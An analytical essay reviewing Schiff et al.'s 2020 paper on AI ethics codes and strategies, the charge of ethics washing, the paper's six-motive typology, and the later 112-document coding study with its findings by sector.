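# Schiff et al.'s 2020 Review of AI Ethics Documents and the Question of Ethics Washing

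## AI ethics documents and the charge of ethics washing, 2016–2019

*What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance* (2020) is a six-page conference paper about the codes, principles and policy strategies on AI that governments, companies and non-profits began to publish in large numbers in 2016. Daniel Schiff, Justin Biddle and Jason Borenstein of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote it with Kelly Laas of the Illinois Institute of Technology.

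By the time Schiff et al. presented their review in February 2020, other researchers had collected and compared dozens of AI ethics documents. Some critics also saw the documents as a way for companies to avoid regulation.

### What an AI ethics document is

An AI ethics document is a public code, set of principles, framework or policy strategy in which an organisation states ethical positions on AI. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such a document from a scholarly article on the same subject because it often represents the organisation's official view.

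The label "AI ethics document" covers very different documents. Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, are a short list of commitments: applications of AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing bias, and be safe and accountable. India's national strategy of the same year runs to 115 pages and is largely about economic development, though it also warns that jobs in customer service and technical support may disappear as richer countries automate the work and take it back. *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, has 294 pages and discusses at length human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, and the prevention of misuse.

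None of these documents is a law. A government strategy may carry some authority over budgets and ministries, but a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue on the basis of the strategy's principles. The documents are also not professional codes like those in medicine. Schiff and his co-authors cite Brent Mittelstadt, who argued in 2019 that AI development lacks what makes medical ethics work: common aims and duties to a client, a professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold practitioners to account. Unlike doctors, machine-learning engineers generally have no licence that can be taken away.

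Companies that do enforce such principles do so through self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules without legal compulsion. According to Schiff and colleagues, its defenders usually argue that governments lack the flexibility or understanding to regulate AI well, or that early regulation would stifle innovation and competitiveness.

### What earlier reviews had asked

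Most researchers who reviewed large numbers of these documents wanted to know whether the documents agreed with each other. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Solidarity appeared in six.

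The three researchers found that issuers who named the same principle differed on how to interpret it, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits for transparency, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. Some recommendations were hard to reconcile, such as using larger and more varied datasets, which might reduce bias, and giving people more control over their own data. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in the collection, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

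A count of this kind cannot show whether a company has reorganised its research around fairness or has only put the word on a web page.

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined only seven statements, using frame analysis to trace which problems and solutions each text presented as common sense. The sample included the founding texts of OpenAI and of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies set up, along with the Montreal and Toronto declarations and the announcement of an ethics board at Axon, the police equipment maker once called Taser.

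Greene and colleagues found that all of these documents presented the arrival of AI as inevitable and its ethics as a matter for experts, chiefly technical ones. The documents applied ethical scrutiny to design but not to business decisions, so the remedy for a harmful system was always a better-built one. The closest to an exception was a line in the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups had drafted, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system when the risk of discrimination is too high. Axon's chief executive said that his ethics board had no veto over the company's plans. Greene and colleagues saw a similarity to many professional codes, which set out the duties of the individual practitioner but do not address the nature of the business.

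Seven prominent statements cannot show how common the pattern is. The paper left out national strategies, and Google's principles were published too late to be included. Still, it raised a question that counting principles could not answer, which was whether the gaps in these texts suited the organisations behind them.

### Ethics as a substitute for regulation

Critics used the term "ethics washing" for presenting oneself as ethical to cover for a lack of matching action, or to hold off regulation. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. In a footnote in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, the technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner (2018) credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Schiff and colleagues cite Wagner's essay when they list ethics washing among the possible motives for writing an ethics document.

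Wagner saw that nearly all policy makers agreed something had to be done about technology, but few could say what. He argued that ethics offered an easy answer for governments unable or unwilling to regulate, and that it gave meaning to existing self-regulatory schemes. "In this world, 'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation,'" he wrote.

His example from industry came from a conference panel. A member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She accepted no responsibility for a scandal in which the company had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. The story shows how someone can claim to be ethical while disregarding a breach of the law, though it is a critic's account of a single speaker.

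Wagner's second example supports his argument better. The European Commission had announced that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for the implementation of those rights. Rewriting a right that people can claim in court as a guideline turns it into what he called a "potential" right, which nobody can claim and which can be breached without legal consequence. The Commission had hinted at stricter rules if the soft approach failed but had not said when. On Wagner's reading, companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone made them binding.

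He did not conclude that ethics was useless. Law and ethics could work side by side, he thought, and many people who worked on ethical frameworks were serious about it. To tell serious ("thick") commitments from "thin" ones he proposed six minimum criteria:

1. Outside stakeholders take part early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for independent external oversight, though it need not be public.
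3. Decision-making is transparent, so that others can see the reasons for a decision.
4. The standards form a stable, non-arbitrary list, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others.
5. Ethics does not take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
6. The organisation states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

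The last two criteria directly address the complaint about substitution. A company could meet the first four in good faith and still use ethics to avoid legal regulation. Wagner judged that both DeepMind and the Commission fell short on many of the six, but he did not assess either against each criterion individually.

Later writers define ethics washing in two ways. Some require an intention, such as misleading the public or delaying a law, while others require only a gap between advertising and conduct. Biddle, a co-author of the 2020 paper, chose the second definition with Nelson and Olugbade in *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (2025), because outsiders can observe what an organisation does but can only guess at what it intends. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. The choice of definition matters for the two best-known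 cases of 2019.

### Two cases from 2019

The first case is the guidelines that Wagner had criticised in advance. The Commission had a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people draft them, and the group presented them on 8 April 2019 after nine months of work. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Members from lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group, while four members were experts in ethics.

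One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told the journalists that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final text does not use "red lines" or "non-negotiable" and instead refers to "tensions" to weigh and document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, supported his account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, as a driving force. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

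Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies' practice of engaging in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. In his essay *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he described the text as both "a compromise of which I am not proud" and the best in the world on the subject.

The industry side described the same months as a success. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued that day, Bonefeld-Dahl called the outcome a breakthrough for a very diverse group that had worked hard to find consensus. She argued that companies and governments needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance" and that trying the guidelines out in practice was the way to avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making. She did not mention red lines. Her case for piloting before setting rules is reasonable, but it does not answer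 Metzinger's complaint that some uses of AI should not be tried at all.

Klöver and Fanta report that the group, which also had to advise the Commission on regulation, broke off its discussion of that subject in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines on time. Work on ethics therefore did delay work on law, whether or not anyone intended it. They also report that a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign over it, so industry was not behind every deletion.

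In the second case, Walker (2019) announced on 26 March 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, that Google had recruited eight outsiders, including Floridi, to advise on hard questions under its AI Principles, which he called an "ethical charter". They would meet four times that year to consider matters like facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and a summary of their discussions would be published.

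The council lasted nine days. One of the eight members declined the invitation within a week, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Vox, in an article the Centre excerpted as *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her remarks about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an old dispute inside Google over military uses of AI. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

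The protesters objected to the council's membership, while Biddle and colleagues focus on its powers. Its members were unpaid volunteers from outside the company who were to meet once a quarter, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice. A council of eight uncontroversial members would have had no more power. By Wagner's criteria, the council offered some outside participation and a promise of openness, but no oversight. It closed before there was any record of Google taking or refusing its advice, so the case against it rests on its design.

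### Bietti's reply

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar then at Harvard, accepted most of this criticism but objected to the conclusions some critics drew from it. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) calls it "ethics bashing" to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy by reducing them to ethics boards and self-governance schemes. A longer version, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), identifies some of the people she had in mind. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, had joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Paul Nemitz had divided the problems of AI into those that society can safely leave to ethics and those that need enforceable, democratically made law.

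Her answer to Nemitz draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people cannot interpret or apply law without relying on moral and political commitments. If so, ethics and law are not rival instruments. Someone who argues that facial recognition needs a statute and not an advisory board is already making a moral argument. This is persuasive as an account of how people argue for laws, but it does not refute Nemitz's practical claim. He could grant that legislators act on moral reasons and still insist that only the enacted rule binds a company. Her answer hardly applies to Wagner, who wanted law and ethics to work in parallel.

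Bietti lists four uses of moral philosophy. It lets people step back from a dispute and compare it with similar ones. It requires them to give reasons for their positions. It moves the discussion from procedure to substance, for example from whether an ethics board has diverse members to whether the board can restrain the company. It can also help opponents find common ground.

Her best illustration is surveillance. One person may object to it because people who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely, but might accept data collection that helps people pursue worthwhile goals, provided everyone shares in the benefit. A second person objects to resulting harms, such as discrimination, and will want measures that reduce them. A third thinks covert watching is disrespectful whatever its results, and will naturally want a ban or something close to one. All three would say that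 surveillance is wrong, but they need philosophy to discover that they want different laws.

Bietti is still critical of corporate ethics. She distinguishes the instrumental value of ethical work, its good effects, from its intrinsic value as an honest search for what is right, and she finds that most in-house efforts fall short on both. A company ethicist may recommend correcting a facial recognition system that identifies white people more accurately than Black people, but usually cannot ask whether the police should have the system at all. Bietti notes that when IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, the pressure came from outside the company after the killing of George Floyd, not from its ethics process. She thinks even well-meant schemes can do harm if they persuade the public that a contested practice has become acceptable. She proposes moving the work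 outside companies, with funding that does not come mainly from the companies under examination.

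## The 2020 paper on who wrote the documents and why

Schiff and colleagues worked from 88 documents published in English between 2016 and July 2019, whereas Wagner and Bietti argued from a handful of prominent cases. Public bodies issued 50 of the documents, companies 20 and NGOs 18. The NGO group included professional associations and mixed coalitions as well as ordinary non-profits.

The team consisted of a policy scholar, two philosophers and a librarian who specialised in ethics codes. They were still coding the documents when they wrote the paper. For each document, two of four coders were recording which of about 25 ethics topics and 15 policy sectors it covered, how widely the issuer had consulted, and how much the text discussed law. The paper therefore offers an argument and few results. It contains counts by sector, some impressions from the reading, and a proposal about motives.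 The full study, with a final sample of 112 documents, came later.

### Who wrote them

The public documents came mainly from wealthy countries and from intergovernmental bodies that Western states dominate, such as the OECD and the G7. China, India and Mexico were the main exceptions. Schiff and colleagues feared that this imbalance would hurt poorer countries even if every document were sincere. Documents from rich service economies discuss healthcare, education, entertainment and finance. Agriculture, tourism and basic infrastructure matter more in much of the Global South, and might attract less research and investment if nobody puts them on the agenda.

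Some strategies could also do direct harm if they succeed. The Mexican report in the collection warns that automation may move manufacturing work back to richer countries, and competition for skilled researchers draws them away from poorer ones. Schiff and colleagues were especially concerned that if a poorer country adopts telehealth and tutoring software in place of doctors and teachers, it may invest less in its own clinics and schools.

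These are predictions, and the authors had no evidence that a topic missing from the documents later loses funding. In their 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues called for research on whether neglect in the documents leads to neglect in practice. They also conceded that the English-only search had probably missed some texts, though they thought low-income countries would be underrepresented in any case.

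Later figures support them on that point. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses numbers from a 2024 UN report, only 7 of the 193 UN member states have taken part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives of recent years, while 118, mostly in the Global South, have taken part in none. Joining an initiative is only a rough measure of having a say in it. There are some signs of change. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points to India's turn as host of the global AI summit and to the AI initiatives of Brazil and South Africa when they led the G20, but still finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from outside the usual powers. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, similarly concludes that the major players have kept significant control of the discussion despite efforts to bring others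 in.

The company documents came mostly from large multinationals, including Google, IBM, Intel, SAP, Baidu and Tencent. Schiff and colleagues worried that such firms could narrow the range of laws that governments consider, for instance by steering them away from stronger antitrust or privacy rules. They gave no example, but Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book in their collection, contains a good one. Microsoft wrote that the problems raised by the concentration of data in a few firms "probably can be addressed within the framework of existing competition law". It also recommended applying the negligence standard already used for software to injuries caused by AI systems. Both positions may be right. Start-ups or consumer groups might have argued otherwise, but few had published anything comparable.

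NGOs were the most varied group, ranging from the Royal Society to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They had the most open drafting process, and some consulted hundreds of people at dozens of events. But they had the least control over how AI was built or used, because an NGO usually has to persuade a company or a government to act. Some of their texts were also so abstract that it was unclear whom they addressed.

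### Six motives in three pairs

Schiff and colleagues then proposed six reasons for which an organisation may produce an ethics document. They changed some of the labels in 2022.

| Pair in 2020 | Pair in 2022 | The two motives |
|---|---|---|
| End goals | Goals | Social responsibility; competitive advantage |
| Target audiences | Strategies | Strategic planning; strategic intervention |
| Signaling | Signals | Signaling social responsibility; signaling leadership |

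Social responsibility is the wish to promote social benefits and reduce the risk of harm. The authors give the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as a likely example, and they also mention the OECD's principles, which call for "inclusive growth, sustainable development, and well-being". Competitive advantage can be economic or political. In its 2017 plan, China's State Council called AI "the new focus of international competition". An organisation can have both aims, and the authors point out that prosperity is itself a good.

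Strategic planning means using a document to change one's own organisation. The United States' 2016 research plan recommended that agencies develop a framework for carrying it out, and France and Qatar presented their documents as starting points for further planning. Strategic intervention means using a document to influence the world outside the organisation. A company may adopt a voluntary code so that legislators see no need for a stricter law. A government may write at length about growth and little about inequality so that readers come to see AI in terms of growth.

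The 2020 label for this pair, "target audiences", does not fit very well. A company might publish its principles publicly mainly so that its own engineers feel bound by them, which would serve an internal purpose through an external audience. Schiff et al. also called the two motives "strategies" further down the same page, and in 2022 they used only that word.

The last pair concerns how an organisation wants others to see it, whether or not the image is accurate. Signaling responsibility can protect a reputation, head off a boycott or set a brand apart. The motive can be innocent, since a firm that has accepted costly scrutiny may want credit for it. The authors name no document as an example, but they remark elsewhere in the paper that the United Kingdom, Canada and Denmark had chosen ethical AI as a niche that helped with national branding.

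The authors give many examples of documents meant to signal leadership. India's strategy lists the countries that had already published one and concludes that India must "take the plunge" to establish a leading role. Malta, with about half a million people, presented itself as "the Ultimate AI launchpad". The authors thought this motive mattered most to those not yet regarded as leaders, since a strategy might get them included in discussions.

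Schiff et al. call the pairs independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the answer to one question does not settle the others. A firm that tries to delay a law may be protecting its profits, or it may believe that a hasty law would do harm. A country that advertises its leadership may really be leading. In 2022 they added that the two motives within a pair can also occur together. These points concern the logic of the categories. Nobody had measured whether, say, the organisations that most want an advantage also do the most signaling.

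The separation is imperfect even in logic. Schiff et al. put the question of how to market one's organisation under strategic planning, although marketing is surely a kind of signaling. In 2022 they described signaling leadership as the wish to be seen as having "a particular sort of competitive advantage", which brings it close to the first pair. A company that persuades the public of its good character has also intervened in its environment. It may be more accurate to speak of two ends and four means of pursuing them.

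### Where ethics washing sits

The authors discuss ethics washing in only a few lines of the 2020 paper. After listing the respectable reasons for an organisation to signal responsibility, they add that it could also do so to hide a lack of real action, or even harm it has caused. They call this "a version of" ethics washing. They do not attribute this motive to any particular organisation, and say only that others before them had thought it could be a factor.

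This covers only half of what critics meant by the term. The authors describe the other half, holding off regulation, under strategic intervention in their typology, but they don't use the term there. A reader who looks only for "ethics washing" will therefore underestimate how much of the paper deals with it. The division is still useful, because a company could keep every promise in a code it wrote to prevent a law, or break its promises when no law was in prospect.

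Schiff and colleagues were more direct in 2022. They defined ethics washing by the gap between image and conduct, and named Google as one of several prominent companies that critics had accused of it, partly because of its advisory council. They reported the accusation without endorsing it.

They also thought some critics had gone too far. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff had written that ethical considerations in AI serve mainly for public relations, and had cited the philosopher Paula Boddington in support. Schiff and colleagues pointed out that Boddington had warned only of "a danger" that codes might end up that way. They rejected a simple division of motives into "sincere" and "disingenuous", and argued that some documents were hard to explain without assuming at least some concern for society.

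Their examples of such documents vary in strength. *Ethically Aligned Design* is a plausible one, given the work that went into it. They also quote the German software company SAP's stated wish to "help the world run better and improve people's lives", but a company with no such concern could write the same sentence. Another example is the European Commission's guidelines, whose drafting led Metzinger to complain of ethics washing. Both readings could be true, since the members of the expert group did not all want the same thing.

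### Microsoft: one book, several motives

Schiff and colleagues use *The Future Computed* to illustrate both competitive advantage and strategic intervention, but the book also contains evidence of other motives. In the foreword, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, propose six principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability. They call it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that principles and good practice are enough. Taken at face value, these statements show social responsibility. A later chapter introduces AETHER, an internal committee of senior staff set up to draft company policy on AI, which is an example of strategic planning. Microsoft also signals leadership by calling itself "a leader" in techniques for protecting privacy.

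The evidence for competitive advantage as a motive is weaker than it looks. Schiff and colleagues quote the statement that the companies and countries that embrace AI will "fare best in the AI era". In the foreword, this is advice to readers about jobs and growth, and it doesn't explain why Microsoft wrote the book. It suggests a commercial motive only if one assumes that Microsoft, which sells AI services, gains when others adopt AI. That assumption is fair, but it comes from knowledge of the company's business.

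The authors quote Microsoft's view that the best regulation comes after everyone has had "sufficient time" to agree on principles. In Smith and Shum's account, the technology matures, society reaches a consensus on values, companies work out best practices, and governments then write the law. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades.

Microsoft used the history of privacy law as its model. An American government report set out general principles in 1973, and the European Union adopted its comprehensive directive in 1995. Narrower laws came sooner, but legislators who followed the model closely could take 22 years to pass a general law. However, Smith and Shum wrote that the problems would require "a new generation of laws", and that it would be a mistake to wait two decades before starting.

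Microsoft could have written all of this to delay regulation, or because it sincerely thought early rules would be bad. To find out which, a researcher would have to look outside the book, for example at which bills the company supported or opposed in the following years.

### Mexico: whose motives?

The organisation behind the Microsoft document is clear, but it is less clear who was behind a Mexican report that Schiff and colleagues use to illustrate three different motives. They cite the hoped-for "early mover advantage" as competitive advantage, the report's role as a blueprint as strategic planning, and the proud description of Mexico as the "first nation in Latin America to join this elite club" as signaling leadership. In 2022 they included the report among the documents of "governments".

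Their reference list complicates this by giving the report seven individual authors and three publishers: the British Embassy in Mexico, the consultancy Oxford Insights, and C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology policy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the background in *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*. The Mexican and British governments jointly commissioned the report through a British fund, and it summarised the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. The strategy was a separate initiative, which the Office of the President launched in March 2018. One of its five actions was to put the report's longer-term recommendations out for public consultation. Gomez-Mont runs C Minds and is one of the report's seven authors, so this is an insider's account. But Malta Business Weekly also described the report as a British Embassy commission that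 offered recommendations for a future national strategy.

Researchers at George Washington University made the same mistake in DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, which presents the report as the country's official plan.

The mix-up matters for any claim about motives. The "elite club" sentence may express the pride of Mexican officials, who had helped to commission the report. It may equally reflect what the consultants thought their clients would like to read, or what British diplomats wanted to show for the money. The ambition did not last either. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that much of the government's digital work stopped after the 2018 election brought in a new administration with other priorities.

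Mexico was one of only three emerging economies that Schiff et al. singled out among the public-sector issuers. Its contribution came partly from British money and a British consultancy, so the range of independent voices was narrower than a list of countries suggests.

### What the typology can establish

Schiff and colleagues admit that they had no systematic method for inferring motives. They say this is difficult because stated motives may differ from actual ones, one organisation may have several conflicting motives, and a document may have several authors. In 2022 they added that even the people who write a document may not be clear about their own motives.

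Without a method, readers tend to judge motives by the source. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) openly accepts this, saying that where a document does not state its motives, one can only make a best guess from where it came from and who was involved. Schiff et al. similarly write that they "expect" many advocacy and human rights groups to be genuinely concerned for society. That is probably true of many, but they assume it without testing it. If analysts assume that NGOs are sincere and companies are strategic, the typology will reproduce those assumptions. They may also misidentify the source, as the Mexican report shows.

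The typology can show that a single document may serve several purposes, and it can sort the motives that organisations openly state, such as India's wish for a leading role. It cannot show how common each motive is or whether any organisation is ethics washing. It is also hard to imagine a document that would disprove the typology, because the six motives combine freely and almost any text will fit some combination.

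One alternative is to ask how organisations behave instead of what they intend. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, starts from a simple game in which a sender sees how a coin has landed and a receiver sees only the sender's message. A message comes to mean "heads" if senders reliably use it when the coin lands heads and use another when it lands tails. By the same logic, a statement of AI principles signals good conduct only if the organisations that issue one behave better. If careless companies can easily publish the same principles, the public learns almost nothing from them, however sincere some of the authors are.

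Rosenstock warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended, because anyone who doubts the message then has to accuse the sender of bad faith. She asks about the sender's behaviour instead of its intentions, a question outsiders have a better chance of answering. Her approach does not explain why an organisation published its principles, which is what Schiff and colleagues wanted to understand.

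Schiff et al. defend the typology modestly, as an "analytic tool" for thinking about an organisation's reasons. In 2022 they compared its six motives to the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, which are deliberately simplified categories that real cases match only in part. On this view, a mixed case like Microsoft's doesn't count against the typology, because the categories are meant to describe such mixtures.

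The tool makes the charge of ethics washing more exact. The critic has to show either that a company sought credit for responsible conduct and its conduct fell short, or that it used its principles to prevent legislation. Showing that the company hoped to profit from its principles is not enough, because a company can want profit and still mean what it says. Schiff and colleagues recommended that researchers add interviews and direct observation to the study of texts to find out what motivated an organisation.

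## The completed study of 112 documents and its successors, 2021–2026

A year after the short paper, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) published the results of their coding in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They compared governments, companies and NGOs because they thought earlier reviewers' search for consensus had hidden differences between the three. The scores also allowed a first check on the suspicion that some of these documents are mainly signals.

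### From 224 candidates to 112 documents

The team had been collecting documents since autumn 2018 through web searches, citations and existing lists. In early 2020 they checked their collection against two of the largest other collections, including that of Jobin and colleagues, and ended up with 224 candidates. To be included, a document had to be public, date from January 2016 to July 2019, exist in English and deal with both AI and ethics. The team dropped most laws, industry standards, academic articles and speeches, along with texts on broader or narrower subjects, such as data ethics or self-driving cars alone. The final sample contained 112 documents, half of the candidates, from 25 countries: 54 public, 26 private and 32 from NGOs. NGO documents accounted for most of the growth since the 2020 paper, which had included only 18 of them.

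The coders scored each document on 25 ethics topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if the text mentioned it in passing and 2 if the treatment was substantive. Treatment was substantive if the topic had its own section or principle, or if the text covered at least two of three things: what the topic means, why it matters and what to do about it. The coders judged this relative to the document's length, so a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2.

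Schiff coded all 112 documents, and his three colleagues took turns as the second coder. The two coders of each document worked separately, then reconciled their scores in meetings that took more than 40 hours in total. They took the remaining disputes to the whole team. They tried to read as little as possible into a text. For example, a statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted under inequality, but it counted under "vulnerable populations" only if it named a vulnerable group. The article gives no rate of agreement before the meetings, so it is hard to tell how much the scores depended on who was coding. The team also merged, renamed and removed a few topics after coding began.

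The coders also scored each document on participation in its writing and engagement with law. For participation, a document was "closed" if a single organisation or small committee wrote it, "semi-open" if several organisations or a moderate number of people did, and "participatory" if many people contributed, for example through workshops or a public comment period. The coders relied on what the document itself said, so they would have scored a company's document as closed if the company consulted widely but the document didn't mention it. For law, a document got 0 if it mentioned regulation only in general terms or not at all, 1 if it named a particular law, and 2 if it discussed how a law applied to an ethical problem of AI. Schiff and colleagues used engagement with law as an "imperfect" stand-in for attention to practice after finding that other signs, such as plans for monitoring, were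 too rare or vague to score.

### Differences between the sectors

About three-quarters of the company documents came from closed processes, while about three-quarters of the public-sector documents came from semi-open or participatory ones, and the NGO documents were similar to the public-sector ones. More than half of the public-sector documents engaged with law in detail, compared with about one in three NGO documents and one in five company documents, or about five of the only 26 company documents in the sample.

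The five highest-scoring topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. All five were prominent in all three sectors, and the list is close to what Jobin and colleagues had found. Priorities otherwise differed by sector. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth. NGOs wrote more than companies did about accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability, which suits their role as watchdogs. Companies gave relatively more weight to social responsibility and trust, and to problems such as bias and transparency, which developers can address by technical means.

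Six topics received the least attention: cultural sensitivity, psychological impacts, misinformation, relations between people, emotional relationships between people and robots, and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) together with threats to human existence. Most documents that raised the last topic dismissed it as uncertain or unrealistic. Schiff and colleagues remarked that this might worry people concerned with long-term AI safety. Human–robot relationships scored low partly because the team had excluded documents that were mainly about robots.

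### Breadth and depth

Schiff and colleagues summarized the topic scores in two measures. Ethical breadth is the number of topics a document mentions, and ethical depth is its average score across all 25 topics. The last row of the table below is calculated from these two measures.

| | Public | NGO | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
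| Breadth (out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average score on the topics covered | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

"Depth" sounds like a measure of how thoroughly a document treats its topics. But every absent topic adds a zero to the average, so a document that covers few topics will score low however well it treats them. Multiplying depth by 25 gives a document's total points, and dividing the total by breadth gives its average score on the topics it actually covers:

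- Private: 0.76 × 25 = 19 points, and 19 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6
- Public: 1.02 × 25 = 25.5 points, and 25.5 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 1.5
- NGO: 1.02 × 25 = 25.5 points, and 25.5 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 1.6

Companies therefore covered fewer topics but treated those they covered about as fully as the others did. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where their own version of the calculation gives about 1.5 to 1.63 for all three sectors. In the main text, however, they count low depth as a second sign, besides low breadth, that companies' engagement may be "more superficial", even though low depth mostly results from low breadth. A document that covered only 12 topics, all of them substantively, would have a depth of 0.96, below the average for governments and NGOs.

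"About as fully" means relative to length, because that is how the coders scored. Company documents had a little over one page for each topic they covered, public documents had more than two, and NGO documents had about three. This comparison is rough, since most of a national strategy may be about research funding or industrial policy.

### Were the companies signaling?

Social responsibility was the top topic in every sector, but companies gave unusual weight to it and to trust relative to other topics. Their documents were also narrower and dealt less with law. Schiff and colleagues suggested that this combination may reflect a signaling strategy that "in part substitutes for genuine concern for social responsibility". They added that organisations can show they are serious in ways the study did not measure, such as hiring, training and engineering practice.

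Document length may also explain some of the findings. A 14-page document has less room for 25 topics or the details of a statute than one of 39 or 46 pages, and a short text is likely to keep the most general themes. Schiff and colleagues concede this, but reply that how a company chooses to present its priorities is also meaningful. That is true, although a company may keep a document short so that people will read it.

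The law score is open to another objection. Governments often wrote these documents to prepare for regulation, which is their job, while companies wrote for customers and were mostly concerned with complying with existing law. A company can also engage closely with law to limit it. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* discusses how competition law and negligence standards should apply to AI, which seems to meet the definition of a 2. Yet Schiff and colleagues used the same book to illustrate how a company might try to hold off regulation.

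They also found that documents with little participation or little engagement with law tended to have less breadth and depth. These were correlations between two variables at a time, and the authors call them inconclusive. Document length could explain all of them. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues released their data on the individual documents in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so another researcher could add page counts and see how much of the gap between the sectors remains after controlling for length.

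The current evidence is compatible with signaling, but sincere companies that wrote short statements for their customers would have produced much the same scores.

### Governments and economic growth

Schiff and colleagues criticized both companies and governments. Public-sector documents emphasized growth and unemployment far more than the others did, but did not pay correspondingly more attention to inequality or human rights. Many governments said openly that their main aim was innovation, often to gain an economic, political or military advantage over other countries. They concluded that an "economic logic" drove the public sector, usually more explicitly than it drove companies, and that critics should examine this logic as well as corporate motives.

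Some of this follows from the choice of documents. The sample included national AI strategies, whose purpose is largely economic, while companies usually put their plans for making money from AI in other documents. Concern about unemployment is also not purely economic, because losing a job harms the worker.

The authors' better evidence comes from the remedies that governments proposed. Governments tended to accept the expected loss of jobs to automation for the sake of innovation, and to offer education and retraining. They gave less attention to larger changes to the welfare system. Some companies also expressed concern about unemployment but left the problem to governments. Schiff and colleagues asked whether this division of labour was wise, and suggested that businesses could do more to prevent job losses and that governments could reward them for it.

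### The comparison with gene editing

Broad participation might make documents more influential as well as broader. Schiff and colleagues argued for this in their 2022 chapter with a comparison to CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Scientists can use it to edit the human "germline" (eggs, sperm or embryos), making changes that later generations inherit. According to the chapter, a concerted effort to state ethical principles and involve the people concerned led to a global consensus that countries should ban this. Schiff and colleagues mainly credit a "robust participatory process", including a 2018 summit whose 500 participants included ethicists and patient representatives.

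The chapter cites two sources for this claim. Araki and Ishii (2014), in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, surveyed 39 countries and found that 29 banned germline modification, nine had unclear rules, and the United States restricted it without a ban. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, examined 61 ethics statements from 2015 to 2018. About 65% opposed allowing germline editing for now, 30% took no clear position, and 5% were open to exploring it further.

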